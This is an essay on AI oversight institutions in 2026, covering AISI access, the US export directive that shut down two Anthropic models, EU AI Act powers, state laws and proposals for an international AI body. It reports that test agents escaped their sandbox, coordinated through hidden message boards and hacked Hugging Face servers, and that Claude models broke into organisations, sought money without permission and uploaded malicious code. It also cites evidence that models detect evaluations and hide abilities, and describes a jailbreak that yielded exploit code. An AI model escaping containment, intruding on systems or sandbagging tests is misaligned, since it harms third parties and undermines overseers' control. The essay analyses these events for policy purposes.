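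In September 2026 AISI found that the US government, as well as developers, could obstruct its access to models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI early access, and AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House asked both companies later that month to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. AISI had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the block was not complete.

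Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request that month. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him cautioning that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

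AISI had lost and regained access within six weeks, and no law or treaty protected that access. The international institution that Norway and Finland proposed in September would face the same risk if it relied on agreements with American companies. A developer willing to admit the institution's testers might still have to turn them away if its own government objected.

### A voluntary framework for American models

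Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

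A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order, and the order bars reading this part as authority for compulsory licensing. CAISI has no named role in the framework. A former Obama administration lawyer called its absence "hard to ignore" in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). Officials must, however, consult the Commerce Department, among other agencies.

The White House then planned to keep the framework secret. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the companies that helped shape it were essentially relying on memory, and that it contained no process for publicly reporting harm that advanced models cause before their release. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a developer did what it agreed to do, so the framework gains little from public pressure.

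### The directive that switched off two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used coercive powers against Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. The department's directive covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, and within hours the company had switched both models off for everyone.

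The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export bureau tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. The directive was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

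Lawyers doubted that the export rules fitted the case. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a provision on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of almost every kind. The letter also cited a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. Neither provision settles whether a company "exports" a model when the model answers a foreigner's questions. The user receives text, not the model's weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

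In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis plausible but saw a difficulty. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

The evidence was also disputed. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

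Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit code. If that is right, the directive removed little capability that attackers could not find elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government published no reasons that could be compared with the results.

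As far as the public record shows, no formal hearing or independent review took place between the accusation and the shutdown either, so the directive lacked the second check against false accusations.

The directive also received little review after it was issued. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a company affected by the shutdown, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the directive. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion might have struggled to get a ruling even if it had continued, because in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a dispute about files for 3D-printed guns, a federal appeals court held that Congress had barred judicial review of the export decisions at issue. Members of Congress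 reportedly wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the directive's legal and technical basis, but their letter could not suspend it.

The government lifted the controls in steps. It let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### Requests after the directive

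As the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier and wider access, its own staff to work beside them, and computing power for their research. It trained a new filter that, by its own measurement, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

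The compulsory directive therefore seems to have increased voluntary monitoring, at least at Anthropic. It cannot be the only cause, because the company had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government "picking the customers", but the company complied. OpenAI may have been more willing to comply because officials had just shown what they could do to a competitor, though it might have agreed anyway.

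Washington continued to prefer agreements to legislation. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside audits. It carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). An auditor could therefore find a serious failure without the public or other governments learning about it. The Paris declaration goes a little further, because its signatories promised to publish their non-sensitive findings.

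On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House working group, told developers to report security incidents and fix them, describing this as a national security duty and not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays other press reports, mentions no way to check compliance and no sanction for ignoring the demand. A developer that did not report an incident would risk the government's displeasure, but it could not tell from the announcement what the penalty might be or whether a court could review it.

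### The EU's powers arrived in stages

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set different start dates for companies' duties and for enforcement. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the Commission about them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by 2 August 2025 into compliance.

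For the first year, the Commission could not punish breaches of these duties. According to the Commission, its AI Office received information from developers and discussed with them how to improve their practices. Most developers subject to these duties also signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet them.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) and the text of the Act describe a ladder of measures:

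- The Commission can require a developer to supply documents and other information.
- It can evaluate a model itself if the information is not enough, and can ask for access through the model's interface or to its source code.
- It can order a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.
- It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

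Refusing a European Commission request for information is itself an offence, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. The Commission must hear the company before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change it. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June.

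So far the Commission has used only the first power. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests that the Commission sent in late August. One set went to leading developers and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

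The Commission then asked Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and broken into outside systems. It sent some questions in October and more on 6 November. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies can report only what they know, and she said they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

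Formal proceedings would be a separate step from these requests, which some newspapers called an investigation. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

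Any case would raise the question of whether the Act applies, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the companies contested that reading in court and won, the Commission would have little authority over the testing period, when these incidents began, despite its strong powers over released models, a gap like the one nuclear inspectors faced in Iraq.

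The Commission also has few people to use its powers. The AI Office's safety unit reportedly has only about 40 staff (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In November, it and other groups warned in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission already has the legal right to evaluate a model, so it needs engineers for this more than new law.

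### American state laws

California passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. The law took effect in January 2026. According to Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025), frontier developers must publish information about their models, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

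The larger developers must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This gives the state some information about models before release, when the EU's authority is in doubt. But the law gives officials no right to enter a laboratory or run their own tests. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, one violation could cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% under the EU's rules.

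New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law as well.

### The UN can assess and convene

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and review published research on AI's risks and benefits. Its annual reports may inform policy but may not prescribe it, and the panel does not cover military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and researchers, scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

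Neither body can demand documents from a developer or visit its premises. The panel can write about an unreleased model only if someone chooses to share information about it. Even this modest role met opposition, and the United States voted against the panel's membership when the Assembly approved it in February 2026. Canada has since proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, but governments have not yet set it up.

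### How voluntary oversight became compulsory

The EU offers the only clear example here of an overseer that first gathered information and later gained power to punish. Its legislators set both dates in the original law, so governments did not have to agree to the penalties again after the first year. The example therefore shows that founders can postpone enforcement, but not that successful monitoring persuades governments to add it later.

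In the United States, compulsion came through export law. The Commerce Department based its June directive on a law Congress passed in 2018, before today's frontier models existed, and the evidence came from a private company. CAISI gained no power to demand models. Because the department also runs CAISI, developers might become more guarded with its testers. Anthropic's promises after the shutdown suggest otherwise, but it is only one company and it wanted its products back, so its promises are weak evidence of how other developers will behave.

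AISI has gone three years without a right to see any model, and in September 2026 it had less access than before. That wait is still short compared with those of the six older institutions discussed earlier, the fastest of which took 11 years to gain a major new power. The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were only four months old in early December 2026, and the Commission had not yet announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under them, so it is too early to say whether they change what developers do.

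| Arrangement | What it can demand | What follows a refusal | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | No legal penalty | 2023 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Nothing; it tests models by agreement | No legal penalty | First agreements in 2024 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; developers may offer up to 30 days' early access | No penalty under the order | June 2026 |
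| White House accord | Nothing enforceable; companies promise controls and audits | No penalty | September 2026 |
| White House demand for incident reports | Reports of security incidents, and repairs | No sanction named | October 2026 |
| Paris declaration | Nothing enforceable; signatories promise disclosure and evaluation | No penalty | November 2026 |
| US export controls | A licence before foreign nationals may use a named model | Civil or criminal penalties | Law of 2018, first known use on a frontier model in June 2026 |
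| EU AI Act | Information, access for evaluation, corrective action and withdrawal from the market | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety information and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
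| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing; they assess research and hold meetings | No penalty | Created in August 2025 |

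## What is the case for starting an AI body with monitoring?

The EU and the United States can already compel AI developers under their own laws. Most proposals for a new international body would have it start with monitoring and add penalties later or not at all. There are four arguments for starting with monitoring. The United States and China might refuse to join a body that could punish them. Nobody can yet measure a model's dangers well enough to base penalties on them. A monitoring body could earn its members' trust before it asked for more power. And a government or company would gain less from capturing a body that cannot coerce.

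### What the proposals would allow

Beyond its clause on a new institution, the September call led by Norway and Finland asks companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, according to the text that the President of Finland published. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. The word "mandatory" suggests that somebody could override a developer's refusal, but the signatories did not specify who.

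Those signatories represent the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. At the launch, none represented any of the Security Council's five permanent members. If the new institution had to refer violations to the Council, as the IAEA does, any of the five could block a penalty.

Canada wants a Technology Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney told Bloomberg in September that it should resemble the Financial Stability Board, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). A board like that could monitor and recommend but not give orders. A few days later his AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a more active body. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the board would evaluate models before release to check that they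 are "aligned", meaning they do what they are supposed to do.

The Financial Stability Board does no comparable testing of banks' new products before they go on sale. To test unreleased models, Canada's board would need either the developers' consent or national laws requiring them to cooperate. Solomon did not say which in those remarks, or claim a power to stop a release. On 3 December he said that Canada wanted to set something up very quickly, but he did not directly answer reporters who asked whether the board would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). In November, Pour Demain and other groups sent an open letter asking EU leaders to back the board, as Uuk reports.

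In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a more detailed path from weak powers to strong ones. His International AI Agency would begin by evaluating frontier models and building the network of national AI safety institutes. Governments would then develop safeguards through their AI summits. The agency would start monitoring compliance and trying out inspections of data centres, the buildings that house the chips used to train models, only after those steps.

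A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar states whose rules the agency had not certified from importing the most advanced AI chips. Belfield notes that the AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The agency would therefore begin by relying on states' consent, but a state that refused certification could eventually lose the means to train frontier models.

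In 2024, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a different model, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. It would carry out the last years of work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Wasil explains that such a plan requires a ban on this research outside the joint facility. Governments would have to stop their own companies' projects at once, and inspectors would have to search for secret ones. This is closer to the Atomic Development Authority of 1946 than to a monitoring body.

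British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He wants independent experts to test the most advanced models, and he wants developers to have a duty to be open about the risks they find, according to El Balad's *كندا*.

| Proposal | What the body would do | Powers that go beyond consent |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Set standards, enable verification and convene states | Mandatory tests before release, with nobody yet named to require them |
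| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Evaluate models before release and make recommendations | None in Carney's or Solomon's September remarks |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Evaluate models, then monitor compliance and inspect data centres | No advanced chips for states without certified rules |
| Joint international laboratory | Carry out the riskiest research in one secure place | A ban on that research everywhere else |

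### Would the United States and China join?

An AI body can do little about models built in countries that don't join it, and the leading developers are in the United States and China. If the threat of penalties would keep those two countries from joining, a body without penalties may be the only kind that could monitor their companies' work.

Founders who drop penalties to attract members usually get a shallower agreement. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much danger the milder rules still remove. Suppose a strict body covers 30% of frontier development and removes half of the danger there, or 15% of the total. A body that covers every developer would do equally well if its milder rules removed 15% of the danger from each, but much worse if they removed only 5%. Developers may also move abroad to escape the strict body. If a third of the work it covered moved, the strict body would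 remove only 10% of the total danger.

Everyone might join a body because it requires nothing of them. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the wording of November's Paris declaration. But he expects it to fail because no regulators will follow it up.

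The American response challenges the participation argument more directly. On 22 September, a day after the launch of the Norwegian and Finnish call, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. The call had not threatened any penalties. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta also did not sign the Paris declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Leaving out penalties did not bring in the countries it was meant to attract.

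Washington has accepted weaker arrangements, however. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, developers answer a long questionnaire about their safety incidents and how they manage risks. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, a commentary published during Canada's G7 presidency, argues that no other transparency scheme has as much support from states and companies, especially the United States and its leading developers. But companies write their own answers, so the scheme's popularity is also consistent with the complaint that a body gains members by asking for little.

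American policy could also change. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU has since renewed its push for a global AI pact. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, saw a chance for talks with the new Congress, though she did not expect quick results. Other governments could start a monitoring body now and let the United States join later, though some may hesitate. When Solomon became Canada's AI minister, he said the country would not act alone if the United States and China were not interested in governing AI, according to paNOW.

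A useful service might attract reluctant states more than the absence of penalties would. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre shares information during a nuclear crisis and receives countries' requests for help. Wasil suggests that a similar centre could help states prepare for AI emergencies. Even a government that dislikes regulation might want a warning that AI agents had broken into another country's computers, and might agree to report its own incidents in return.

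### Can anyone measure a dangerous model?

AI has no unit of danger comparable to the one nuclear inspectors use. They can weigh the material they are looking for, and the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Two competent inspectors who measure the same store should get nearly the same answer.

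Governments have used computing power as a substitute for measuring what a model can do. According to Belfield, 10²⁶ operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training a model, had emerged by 2024 as the level that triggers extra scrutiny. Regulators can estimate this number before training begins, whereas they often learn what a model can do only after it exists. But developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power, and the number doesn't capture those gains.

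Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years, well below the threshold. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it applies only to a few frontier models, which would leave that ability even further below it. A rule that punished unreported training above the threshold would then miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if computing power stopped being the main source of progress.

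Testers can examine a model's abilities directly, but their results depend partly on the tools and instructions they give it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, also cites evidence that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to weights and training records does not solve this problem. A body that fined developers when their models failed a test might reward those whose models were best at hiding what they could do.

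Rost compares six AI oversight arrangements, from those for software that predicts reoffending for American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Courts could fix much of the problem with the software by making its owner disclose how it works, so that any trained statistician could check it. AI medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, are a somewhat harder case. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 of them, most of them narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. None used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agency can order recalls and withdraw a device from the market, and Rost rates its accountability as strong.

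The medical example suggests that a regulator can use strong powers well if it understands the products it regulates. Rost's comparison cannot establish this, since one person made all the ratings and the most capable systems in the sample also had some of the weakest institutions. But the idea is consistent with what governments have admitted. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed only that month to creating a common framework to evaluate frontier models. They also wanted test results to become more comparable between countries, which implies that the results were not already comparable.

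But a body can penalise some kinds of misconduct without measuring danger. It can establish whether a developer reported an incident on time, answered a request for documents or let evaluators in. The EU can already fine companies that withhold information, regardless of what scientists think about dangerous capabilities. Officials who know little about a technology have good reason to delay penalties for building a dangerous model, but not to let developers keep their test results secret, because knowing little makes them need that information more.

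Rost's argument is also a problem for monitoring. If models conceal their abilities during tests, an agency could run such tests for years and learn little. It would have to check its methods as well as the models. For instance, separate teams could test the same model without sharing results and record their predictions, which the agency would then compare with what happened after release. Developers will release more capable models while this work is under way, and it requires deeper access than many of them would volunteer.

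### Would a good record earn more power?

A developer that admits outside testers risks losing its secrets. Belfield cites a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that grades AI developers' security from one to five. In 2024 no company reached level three, at which it could probably stop a cybercrime syndicate. An international monitor that kept copies of models would give thieves another target. States and companies are more likely to accept compulsory access if the monitor has already kept secrets and got its facts right for some years.

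A monitor can lower the risk by collecting less information. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge, a kind of mathematical puzzle, to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip does not reply in time, it may be busy with a training run that nobody reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. A developer could accept this check long before it would let foreign officials examine its models.

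Britain and Canada plan to build on existing trust. In October 2026 they renewed an AI security partnership under which they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. These channels make it easier for allies to cooperate, but China would have a reason to distrust any wider body that grew out of them. It could point to Iraq, where US intelligence reportedly used UN inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on the government.

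A monitoring body can earn trust without gaining new powers. The test-ban commission has monitored nuclear explosions accurately for decades and still cannot send an inspector to a test site. The prospect of new powers may even damage the trust meant to justify them. A developer that expects the monitor to gain the right to fine it in five years has a reason to hide information that could later be used as evidence.

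Members could reduce this fear by promising never to penalise a developer for what it disclosed voluntarily in the early years. Some dangerous conduct would go unpunished, but the monitor would at least know about it. The European human rights system is somewhat encouraging, because its members made accepting individual complaints compulsory after all of them had done so voluntarily. But that took 45 years, and those governments were much closer politically than the United States and China are.

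The best test of the monitor's record is whether later events confirmed its findings, especially those that a powerful member disputed at the time. Popularity would be a poor measure, because members may like an agency that has never embarrassed them, even if it has done so by avoiding difficult subjects.

### Who would control a coercive body?

A body that could stop a training run or ban a model would influence which companies and countries lead in AI, so they would have strong reasons to try to control it. Some people already think that companies calling for restraint want to protect their lead. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to loosen competition law so that companies could work together on safety. CityNews reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies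 of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". It also reports that French finance minister Roland Lescure said the leading companies wanted to slow down everyone behind them so that they could stay in first place.

Gomez and Lescure have interests at stake, since Cohere competes with Anthropic and France is home to Mistral AI. But competing interests make capture likely. Canada's government, for example, announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere in the autumn of 2026, while promoting the Technology Stability Board. If the board could block releases, Canadian officials would help judge the competitors of a company their government had invested in.

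Belfield's scheme could give chip-exporting states even more influence. Besides the agency and the chip agreement, he explores a US-led project in which allied governments and companies would build frontier AI together. If all three went ahead, countries outside the alliance might suspect that the agency was withholding certification to protect the project. China would have particular reason to worry, because the chip agreement would build on export controls that the United States already uses against it.

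Members may also find it hard to take back a power that someone has captured, because the government that benefits can block any treaty amendment that needs unanimity. A dishonest monitoring report can do damage too, but other experts can publish a rebuttal while the developer keeps working.

On the other side, governments can already abuse coercive power over AI without an international body. The American directive of June 2026 shut down two models by private letter, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. Rost's standard for preventing domination is that the people affected by a decision can challenge it, have it reviewed and get it overturned. An international body that published its reasons and had an independent court would come closer to that standard than the directive did. But unless governments also agreed to limit their own use of export controls, developers would face the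 new body's powers in addition to national ones.

A monitor that relies on companies' consent can also be captured. If it needs a company's permission to test the next model, it has a reason to be gentle about the current one. A government that can tell its companies to withhold models from a monitor, as Washington did with Britain's institute in September, has influence over both the companies and the monitor. A legal right of access would make the monitor more independent. This would give it one coercive power, but whoever captured the monitor could not easily use that power to shut down a rival.

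## What is the case for starting an AI body with coercive powers?

Advocates want an AI body to have coercive powers from its first day mainly because they expect AI systems to become dangerous, and the companies behind them powerful, long before a monitoring body could gain stronger powers. They also doubt that developers will hold back voluntarily while their rivals press on.

### AI moves faster than institutions

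The fastest of the six older institutions took 11 years to gain a major new power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computing power used to train leading AI models had grown by a factor of 1.5 billion in 14 years. That is a doubling about every five and a half months. At that pace, it would grow by a further factor of 16 million in 11 years.

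The trend probably cannot last that long, because developers would run short of money and electricity. Computing power is also only an input, so it does not measure what a model can do. But the argument holds even if the figures are far off. At a tenth of the pace, training would still use about five times as much computing power after 11 years. Al Ramiah and colleagues also cite a 2025 forecast that leading companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, though this is a judgement and not a measurement.

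A body that starts with coercive powers could have them sooner than one that starts with monitoring, even though it may take much longer to set up. Suppose governments could agree on a monitoring body in two years, and it then needed 11 more to gain coercive powers. Starting with a coercive body would be faster if governments could negotiate it in less than 13 years. But it could not monitor anyone until the negotiations finished, and they might fail.

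In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to set international "red lines" that AI developers must not cross. They wanted these limits in operation by the end of 2026 "with robust enforcement mechanisms", as Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Their statement did not specify the limits, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any.

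Fast progress also makes binding rules go out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a survey of proposals, describes some researchers' plans for members to review a treaty's technical limits every year, and others' for reviews every couple of months. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the European Commission can already update the EU's computing threshold without full parliamentary approval. An international body would need similar authority to keep its limits current. Governments could then be slower to agree, because they would be giving the body power to change the rules as well as enforce them.

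### When the first disaster cannot be undone

Institutions have often gained powers after a crisis exposed a gap. An AI body could not rely on this if the first serious crisis were an engineered pandemic or a system that permanently escaped human control. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

If such a disaster is possible, the power to fine someone afterwards is of little use. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish proactive enforcement, such as a licence that a developer needs before it can train a large model, from reactive enforcement, such as seizing chips after a violation. The argument from irreversible harm supports only proactive enforcement.

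Many people reply that smaller incidents will come first and persuade governments to act. Whether that happens depends on how often incidents occur and how governments respond. Suppose, for illustration, that small incidents are ten times as common as irreversible disasters, but only one in five leads governments to create effective powers. There would then be two useful warnings for every disaster, so a disaster would come before any useful warning a third of the time. If every small incident led to effective powers, the chance would fall to one in 11. Both figures assume that disasters do not become more likely as models improve.

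### The July 2026 breach as a warning

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit certain software flaws. The tests should have kept the agents off the internet. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, agents from a swarm of more than 1,200 got online anyway, communicated through hidden message boards, and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a New York company that provides tools for building AI applications.

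Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI took several days to realise that its models were loose. Anthropic then searched for similar cases and found that several of its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. All these incidents seem to have done limited damage.

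So smaller incidents did come before any disaster. But Anthropic missed its own until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and governments cannot respond to incidents nobody has noticed. A right to inspect developers' test records might have revealed the April incidents sooner.

On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to use independent auditors to investigate OpenAI's breach, MeriTalk reported. "We could not have asked for a clearer warning shot," the groups wrote, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. They also wanted a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action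 as AI Models Improve* (2026).

Early reactions elsewhere were mild, and The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained that "barely anyone treated it as a scandal." The Norwegian and Finnish call in September cited systems that had broken into real networks. But that call, the White House accord, Washington's demand for incident reports and the European Commission's questions created no new legal power to inspect or penalise a developer.

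This counts against the idea that small incidents will bring reform in time, but five months is a short test. Governments took six years to move from the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme to the Additional Protocol. A more awkward possibility is that an incident mild enough for everyone to recover from is also too mild to change many governments' minds.

People also disagree about what lesson to draw from the July breach. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who disagrees with many of his colleagues about AI's dangers, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not a threat to human existence, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, concluded that safety requires open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender", as Common Dreams reported.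 A body that restricted access to powerful models would do nearly the opposite of what he wanted.

Even if LeCun is right about the engineering, the breach is still an argument for some coercion. An oversight body might have prevented the attack if it had the power to require developers to isolate such tests, to check the tests' internet connections, and to stop any tests that did not comply.

### A penalty can end a race

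A developer that delays a risky model gives its rivals time to get ahead. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers got 4 each if both waited and 2 each if both released their models. If only one released, it got 5 and its rival got 0.

Now suppose a body always imposes a penalty of 3 on a developer that releases its model early. If its rival waits, a developer gets 4 by waiting and only 2 by releasing. If its rival releases, it gets 0 by waiting and loses 1 by releasing. Waiting is better for each developer whatever its rival does, so both wait and get 4, and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect if the body always applied it. If the body applied it only half the time, the penalty would have to be above 4.

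A company could therefore sincerely want a rule that restricts it, provided the rule also restricts its rivals. At the UN in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions about AI alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that the Security Council work on an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that AI was "progressing at a rate that our society might not be ready for", according to Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data*. Their companies are still competing to build more capable models.

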